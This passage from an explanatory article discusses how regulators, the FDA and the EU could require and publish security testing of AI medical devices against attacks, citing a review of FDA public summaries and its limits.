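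Regulators could combine the two approaches. Some controls need the same absolute rule for every device, such as rejecting every model file with an invalid signature. For attacks on the model, regulators could require a minimum set of test methods for each type of device, revise it every year and publish the results in a common format. Clinicians and regulators could then set a pass mark for one use at a time, starting with devices that act without a human check. Manufacturers would still have to test attacks specific to their own product.

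### What the public can see

For now, outsiders usually can't find out which tests a manufacturer ran. The best evidence is still the review by Mitra and colleagues, who used data up to April 2025. They found that for over 65% of devices, the FDA's public summaries gave either no security assessment method or one they considered inadequate.

That figure includes both manufacturers that reported no assessment and those whose assessments the researchers judged inadequate. The researchers are developing their own method of analysing connected devices and believe existing techniques aren't sufficient, so other reviewers might call fewer assessments inadequate. Some manufacturers in the remaining group used proprietary methods, which made the quality of their assessments hard for the researchers to judge.

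Most of the devices included in the 65% calculation were also authorised before section 524B took effect, so the figure can't show how well manufacturers comply with the current law. Mitra and colleagues did find that recent summaries mention security assessments more often. A count limited to devices authorised since March 2023 would be more useful, particularly if it separated summaries that report no assessment from those that report a weak one.

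Even if the FDA keeps the full test reports private, a summary could safely state whether the manufacturer tested the model against altered inputs, who ran the test and on which version. The EU makes even less public for most AI software, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. A hospital that wants to know how a program performed under attack will usually have to ask the manufacturer, and can make an answer a condition of purchase.
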